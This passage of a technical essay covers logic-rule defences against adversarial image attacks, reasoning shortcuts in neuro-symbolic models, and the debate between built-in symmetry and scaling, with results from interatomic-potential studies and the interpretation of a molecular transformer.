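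Other defences, such as LOGICDEF, look for conflicts between objects in a scene. This can catch an absurd error, like a toothbrush beside a bus, but it can miss a dangerous error that looks plausible. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign breaks no rule about which objects belong together, because both are normal in a street. Researchers have also defeated context checks with attacks that took the expected context into account. Conversely, a check can flag a correct prediction when the scene is unusual, such as a passenger carrying a toothbrush onto a bus.

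Some systems use rules only to decide whether to reject an answer. This avoids having to work out which detector is wrong, but every additional rule adds false alarms. If a system has ten rules and each wrongly flags 2% of unmodified pictures, independently of the others, the system rejects 1 − 0.98¹⁰ of them, or about 18%. A higher threshold for rejection reduces the false alarms but also lets an attacker who knows the threshold violate the rules more without being rejected.

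### Guarantees that include the rules

*Certifiably Robust Learning via Knowledge-Enabled Logical Reasoning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to certify the robustness of a system that combines neural networks with logic rules. Li also helped develop KEMLP.

Randomised smoothing first bounds each model's probability for every change to the picture within an ℓ2 limit. A Markov logic network then combines the models by giving every combination of answers a weight, which is higher if the combination satisfies more rules. The last step computes the lowest probability the correct answer could have when all the models' probabilities stay within their bounds.

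Suppose an attacker can lower the main classifier's probability of "stop sign" to 0.3. The classifier alone then has no guarantee. But a separate octagon detector is harder to fool, and its probability can't fall below 0.95. The rule "if it is octagonal, it is a stop sign" multiplies the weight of every combination that satisfies it by 20. In the worst case, the weights are:

| Combination | Calculation | Weight |
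|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, octagonal or not | 0.3 × 20 | 6.000 |
| Not a stop sign, not octagonal | 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 | 0.700 |
| Not a stop sign, octagonal (breaks the rule) | 0.7 × 0.95 | 0.665 |

The probability of "stop sign" is 6/7.365, or 81%, so no permitted attack can change the answer. If the attacker could lower the octagon detector's probability to 0.2, the same calculation would give 35%, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The rule therefore makes the prediction robust only if the octagon detector is already robust.

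Li reports that certifying a Markov logic network exactly is too slow to be practical, so the method calculates bounds instead. The table compares the share of pictures with a guarantee at the two largest ℓ2 limits in Li's results. PrimateNet is a set of ImageNet pictures of primates, with rules about which classes include or exclude each other:

| Data and limit | Smoothing alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
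| Road signs, second-largest limit | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Road signs, largest limit | 50.7% | 62.5% |
| PrimateNet, second-largest limit | 47.4% | 69.1% |
| PrimateNet, largest limit | 16.1% | 43.5% |

This guarantee is better evidence than KEMLP's attack results because it holds even if the attacker knows every rule and targets every model. Accuracy on unmodified pictures didn't fall. However, the guarantee covers only changes within a small ℓ2 limit, not stickers.

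The comparison has the same gap as KEMLP's. Smoothing alone uses one classifier, whereas the version with rules uses several networks trained on additional labels. Li's results don't include a version with the same networks but scrambled rules.

For larger problems, Li proposes replacing the Markov logic network with a graph neural network, which learns how to combine the models' answers. This makes the method faster, but the learned combination is probably harder to read than a list of weighted rules.

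### Right answers from wrong symbols

Li lists explanations as a by-product of the rules, since a broken rule shows which answers conflict. In KEMLP, a user can also see how much the main classifier and each rule contributed to the final score. These contributions are a faithful explanation of the answer, because the scores fully determine it. But the explanation uses symbols such as "octagon", and a symbol may not mean what its name suggests.

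The problem is most serious in neuro-symbolic predictors that learn their symbols without annotations. In these predictors, a neural network converts an input into symbols, and a reasoning layer applies fixed rules to the symbols to derive the label. The training data usually includes only these labels, because having people annotate every symbol is expensive.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate what can go wrong with sums of handwritten digits. The rule is that the label equals the first digit plus the second, and the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network reads each digit separately. It could learn either of these readings:

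| Picture | Intended reading | Alternative reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the alternative reading, the first sum becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second becomes 1 + 4 = 5. The model gets both labels right and follows the rule of addition, although it misreads every digit. Given a new pair, 2 and 4, it reads them as 4 and 3 and answers 7 instead of 6.

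Such a solution is a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of learned symbols that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true symbols. The paper also shows how to count shortcuts. In the example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the data. One is correct and the other 59 are shortcuts.

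More photographs of the same two sums wouldn't rule out any of the 60 readings. Adding the sum 2 + 4 = 6 reduces them to six, and adding 2 + 2 = 4 as well leaves only the correct one. For some rules, even every possible example isn't enough to rule out the wrong readings. If the label says only whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even, a model can flip the first two bits every time and still always get the label right.

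Reasoning shortcuts differ from concept leakage, in which a score carries extra information besides its concept. With a shortcut, the symbol can stand for something else entirely, so rounding its score to 0 or 1 doesn't help. A neuro-symbolic predictor can therefore meet two of the three premises for explainability, since its symbols have familiar names and the label depends only on them. It can still fail the remaining premise, that each symbol means what its name says. A user who sees "3 + 6 = 9" under a picture of a 4 and a 5 will notice the error, but may have no way to spot a similar one with medical images or sensor data.

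### A pedestrian mistaken for a red light

Both papers show why this matters with the example of a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian. A model that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops when it should, so the mistake does not increase its training loss. But if engineers reuse the model's symbols in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, the ambulance may drive towards people.

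Marconato and colleagues tested three well-known ways of combining networks with logic. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all combinations of symbols that produce the label. The semantic loss penalises predictions that break the rules, and logic tensor networks do something similar with rules that can be partly true. The training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

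| Method | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

The models predicted the correct sums but misclassified almost every digit. Someone who checked only the sums would conclude that the logic-based methods worked well.

Models can also learn shortcuts when the training data are complete. In another test, the training data covered all 100 pairs, and Marconato and colleagues examined 30 well-trained models for each method. When the network could look at both pictures together, between 83% and 100% of the models had learned shortcuts, because the network could output any two digits with the right sum. When the network had to read each picture separately, none of the models had. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), shortcuts are possible whenever the rules allow the right label to follow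 from the wrong symbols, so the problem isn't specific to one method.

### Remedies and their cost

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the loss and the architecture, and each suggests a remedy:

| Remedy | Why it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the symbols | Fixes their meaning directly | People have to annotate examples |
| A second task with the same symbols | A wrong reading has to work for both tasks | A suitable task may not exist |
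| Reconstructing the input from the symbols | Different digits can't share one symbol | Difficult for complex pictures, and digits can still swap names |
| A separate reading of each object | Leaves far fewer possible readings | Fails if the data omit important combinations |

On a small set of pairs, models that learned only addition had a digit score of about 0, while models that learned both addition and multiplication scored between 98.3 and 99.8. Using both tasks rules out many readings of the digits, because 3 and 6 have the same sum as 4 and 5 but a different product.

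With only 16 training pairs, no single remedy was enough for any of the three methods. Combining symbol labels with a penalty that pushes the network to use all ten digits raised the digit score to 98.6 for logic tensor networks and 88.0 for DeepProbLog, but only to 41.5 for the semantic loss. A remedy that works for one method may therefore fail for another.

The cost is clearer in BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. The F1 scores were:

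| Model | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the penalty for using too few symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labels for the symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept model without logic rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Training with symbol labels made the symbols much more accurate but reduced the accuracy of the actions by about three points. The concept model, which also learned from symbol labels, did slightly better than the last two DeepProbLog versions on both measures. But it also uses unnamed concepts, so its symbols don't fully explain its actions. Unlike the concept model, DeepProbLog guarantees that its actions obey the rules. In this test, the quality of the symbols came mostly from the labels rather than the rules.

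Later work has tried to reduce the labelling needed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) builds the symbols around prototypes and reports significant improvements with very few labels on digits and BDD-OIA. It uses RSBench, a 2024 collection of tasks for measuring reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) notes that RSBench also includes formal procedures that designers can use to check whether a task permits shortcuts before they train a model.

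Another approach, used by the 2024 method BEARS, accepts that the data may not determine what the symbols mean and makes the model express its uncertainty. For the sum 9, a model may be unable to tell whether the digits are 3 and 6 or 4 and 5. Many neuro-symbolic systems can't represent this uncertainty correctly because they treat the two digits as independent. If they assign some probability to both 3 and 4 for the first digit and to both 5 and 6 for the second, they must also assign some to the pair 4 and 6, which adds up to 10. Expressing the uncertainty correctly would at least let users know not to trust the symbols, even if it didn't resolve which reading is right.

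The overview by Marconato and colleagues, revised in August 2026, still describes effective remedies without a large annotation cost as an open problem.

KEMLP avoids the worst of this problem because its auxiliary models have their own labels. But the stop sign is the only octagon among its 12 signs, so the labels "octagon" and "stop sign" apply to exactly the same training pictures. The octagon detector sees only the sign's border, so it cannot read the word STOP, but it could still have learned the border's colour instead of its shape. An attacker who alters the colour might then fool both the main classifier and the octagon detector.

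## Built-in knowledge compared with learning from more data

If an octagon detector has learned to respond to red, its designers can look for a better way to encode the shape. They can also collect more photographs, including faded stop signs and red signs of other shapes, until colour no longer predicts the label. Researchers have long disagreed about which approach eventually works better.

### The Bitter Lesson

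The best-known argument for relying on computation comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases it on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
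4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

He attributes this mostly to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same, and under that assumption human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Encoding that knowledge also takes time away from methods that benefit from more computation.

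Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search and self-play succeeded 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT.

The vision example supports Sutton's conclusion less well. He writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution builds in some geometry. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. His history is better evidence against building in detailed knowledge of a task, such as chess strategy, than against building in a simple symmetry.

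Sutton's argument also assumes that more computation can make up for missing knowledge. A Go program can use more computation to generate new data by playing itself. But P-NET had data from only 1,013 tumours to learn from, and faster computers wouldn't have added any more. Sutton's examples concern performance, so they don't show whether scale makes a system explainable or hard to fool.

### The case for starting with structure

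Lake and colleagues (2017), Battaglia and colleagues (2018) and Marcus (2020) defend built-in structure, arguing that people learn from few examples because they start with it. For example, someone who expects objects to keep their shape when they turn may recognise a new road sign from another angle after seeing it once, whereas a network without this knowledge built in may need pictures from many angles.

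A second argument, from physics, is that symmetries and conservation laws are "not heuristics but truths about the world". *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) uses these words to summarise criticism of Sutton, including a reply called "The Bittersweet Lesson". For example, rotating an isolated molecule never changes its energy, whereas a chess player's rule of thumb may be wrong.

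In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues explain why built-in knowledge might help even with unlimited data. They describe learning as narrowing down a set of possible functions. An ordinary network starts with almost every function, while an equivariant network starts with only those that respect the symmetry, so it may need fewer training steps to find a good function.

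The benefit of built-in knowledge should be easiest to see when data is limited. *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2022) reproduces plots of accuracy gains across 70 datasets for both fully connected networks and graph networks. One technique turns background knowledge into yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a molecule contains three fused benzene rings.

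*Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment* (2021) describes a typical test of this kind. It compares two graph networks that receive background knowledge in different ways against one that receives none. Neither comparison includes a control network given scrambled knowledge, so any improvement may come from something other than the chemistry.

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, which chemists otherwise get from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. According to *Position* (2026), an equivariant model called NequIP, trained on 133 arrangements of water and ice, was at least as accurate as an earlier model trained on 133,500.

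However, this doesn't measure the value of symmetry itself, because almost all competitive models of this type already have rotational symmetry built in. NequIP differs because its internal layers carry directions that turn with the molecule. *Position* reports that, in a controlled comparison of models with the same number of weights, this made errors fall faster as the training set grew. But Creed and colleagues note that the advantage in data efficiency often disappears when researchers control for the extra parameters.

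### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, is the most prominent example supporting Sutton's view. It dropped the equivariant module that its predecessor used to produce structures. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers found no benefit from equivariance and instead used data augmentation, training the model on randomly transformed copies of the examples.

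The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* counts AlphaFold 3 among the surprises for its author, who had expected built-in symmetry to work better on complicated problems. The essay suggests that built-in symmetry may work better only until the training set passes a certain size relative to the complexity of the symmetry, after which learned symmetry would do better.

AlphaFold 3 shows that a model can be excellent without an equivariant architecture. But the developers also changed other parts of the design, so its success doesn't show how well an equivariant version would have done with the same data and computation.

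### Comparisons at equal computation

Brehmer and colleagues made such a comparison on a simpler problem, using a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and an equivariant transformer. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects moved and collided under gravity. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted their positions at a third.

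The standard transformer wasn't free of built-in knowledge either. Both networks ignored the order of their inputs, and both kept each object rigid.

Brehmer and colleagues gave the networks budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and fitted a curve to the lowest error L for each budget C:

standard: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

With 10¹⁸ operations, the formulas give an error of about 0.0000154 for the standard network and 0.0000079 for the equivariant network, or roughly half. The standard network would need about 13 times as much computation (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error.

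The practical advantage may be much smaller, because the budgets are theoretical counts and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant network's software used the hardware particularly inefficiently.

It is also unclear whether the advantage would last. Taken literally, the two curves meet at about 10²⁷ operations, roughly 100 times the compute used for the largest language models in 2024. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the results are compatible with an advantage that never shrinks.

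With little data, the standard network did much worse than the one with built-in structure, which is consistent with the argument for building structure in. Data augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times. This partly supports Sutton's view, because computation replaced built-in knowledge. But the designers still had to know the symmetry to transform the examples correctly.

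Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted an exponent γ, where the error is proportional to 1/C^γ. The last column of the table follows from the exponents:

| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Reduction in error from 10 times the computation |
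|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None built in | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features | 0.403 | 60% |

Encouraging the symmetry with a penalty instead of building it in left the unconstrained network's exponent unchanged, although the penalty required six times as much computation per example. Data augmentation prevented overfitting when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated a small dataset 100 times, but it didn't improve the exponent either.

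If these trends continue, built-in symmetry becomes more valuable with scale, which contradicts Sutton's third observation. However, symmetry alone probably doesn't explain the exponents. The networks also differ in how many atoms they process together, and eSEN's exponent improved when its features became more detailed, although its symmetry stayed the same. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotations have only three dimensions, while a molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates. Removing three coordinates shouldn't change the exponent so much, and they have no theory that explains why it does.

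The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline, a common problem in machine learning for physics. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simple network that passed messages between atoms because ordinary transformers became unstable in their tests. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, did train a plain transformer, with a billion parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry or list of neighbouring atoms. On some measures, it was about as accurate as eSEN with the same training data and computation.

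Work from 2026 hasn't settled whether building in symmetry is better than learning it from more data. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, report leading speeds for their own equivariant models, which weakens the objection that such models are too slow for very large datasets. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that data augmentation multiplies the computation needed for training, but that removing the symmetry constraint may make training easier.

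Data quality can matter as much as built-in knowledge or the amount of data. Creed and colleagues cite models trained on about 400,000 carefully chosen structures that matched or outperformed models trained on a dataset 250 times larger. They consider it an open question whether built-in physics will remain an advantage at extreme scale.

### Learned symmetry without a guarantee

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model has fully learned a symmetry. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained models with 14 checks that don't require knowing the correct energy. One check rotates a small cluster of atoms at random. The predicted energy should stay the same, and the forces should turn with the cluster. The score is

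exp(−d/λ)

where d is the deviation from perfect behaviour and λ sets the tolerance. A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose deviation equals λ scores 0.37. For models with built-in rotational symmetry, the deviation is no larger than the computer's rounding error. Models that learned the symmetry from rotated copies deviate by more, which shows how much their predictions still depend on orientation.

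*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found a similar weakness in image models. Every type of model was less equivariant on new data than on its training data, although trained transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks.

Energy conservation is another example. Some fast models predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. If an atom moves around a loop and returns to its starting point, the forces should do no net work. If a model's forces add 0.01 units of energy per loop, 1,000 loops add 10 units. The model can have a small error on every test structure and still ruin a long simulation. Creed and colleagues therefore recommend energy-based models where physical consistency is essential.

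A model is guaranteed to respect only the symmetries its designers built in. Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that many equivariant models build in rotations but not mirror reflections, so they have to learn reflections from data.

### Does scale make models robust?

None of these molecular comparisons tested adversarial attacks. For images, ordinary training on more data doesn't seem to provide adversarial robustness. For example, most of the 118 models in the survey by Hoak and colleagues would have scored close to zero at the usual attack limits.

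Adversarial training provides some robustness, and it fits Sutton's recipe well because it combines learning with a search for input changes that cause errors. It relies on one human assumption, that a small change in brightness doesn't change the right answer, but it needs no built-in knowledge of shapes or parts, such as octagons or wheels.

Adversarial robustness also benefits from scale, though the returns are limited so far. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard learned from 300 million synthetic images, yet it still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures, a high error rate for a data set with only ten classes.

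Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because an attack can change a picture so much that people no longer agree with the original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore studies human judgements as well as the effect of scale.

There is little evidence that knowledge adds much to adversarial training. KEMLP's rules added only 2.3 points to an adversarially trained classifier when the attack targeted a copy of the whole system. StablePDENet's physics penalty improved on adversarial training, but its developers didn't design an attack against it.

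A fair test would compare adversarially trained models with and without built-in knowledge, using equal computation at each of several scales and adaptive attacks on every model. If Sutton is right, the benefit of built-in knowledge should shrink as computation grows.

The adversarial robustness of the largest image-and-text models of 2025 and 2026 is harder to judge. The companies that build them usually keep the weights private, so outsiders can't compute the gradients that the standard attacks need, and a failed attack without gradients is weak evidence of robustness. Shah and colleagues' 2026 test of vision-language models didn't alter any pictures, so it doesn't show how the models handle altered ones. The title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that the general problem remains unsolved.

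### Finding structure after training

A model without built-in structure may still learn structure that people can recognise. Kreiman and colleagues looked for it in their transformer's attention weights, which determine how much information each atom takes from the others. In the early layers, doubling the distance between two atoms cut the attention to roughly a quarter, as it does electrostatic force. In later layers, doubling the distance only halved the attention, as it does electrostatic energy.

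In the transformer's early layers, attention dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). This matches the cut-off distances that designers of physics-based networks choose by hand. The transformer's internal representations of the elements also reflected the periodic table, with the noble gases in a group of their own.

These patterns are suggestive, but an attention weight isn't a force, and later calculations determine how the model uses the information. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about attention applies here too. Kreiman and colleagues also found parts of the network in which attention increased with distance or followed other patterns hard to anticipate, so an explanation based only on the familiar patterns would be incomplete.

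They got stronger evidence from artificial data, for which they chose the energy law themselves. The energy of each pair of atoms was 1/r^α, where r is the distance between them and α was 1, 2 or 4. They then estimated α from the attention weights alone. The estimates correlated closely with the true values, with an R² of 0.98, although their absolute values were well off when the model and dataset were small. More data and larger models made the estimates more accurate.

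This shows that attention can reflect a physical law that nobody built into the network, but not yet that the model calculates the energy from that pattern. Researchers could test this by changing how attention falls with distance and checking whether the predicted energies change accordingly.

Structure found after training has a clear advantage as an explanation because it comes from what the network learned, whereas a built-in name such as "octagon" only records what the designer intended. The disadvantage is that people have to recognise it. Kreiman and colleagues could compare the attention weights with electrostatics because physicists already knew the law, but a network for reading tumour data may contain patterns that no biologist has a name for.

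The two approaches can also work together, as when Lemos and colleagues built two of Newton's laws into a network and then extracted the law of gravitation from the trained network. Because those laws were built in, they knew which part of the network computed the force. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer has no such part, so researchers have to find where the model represents the physics before they can test whether the model uses it.
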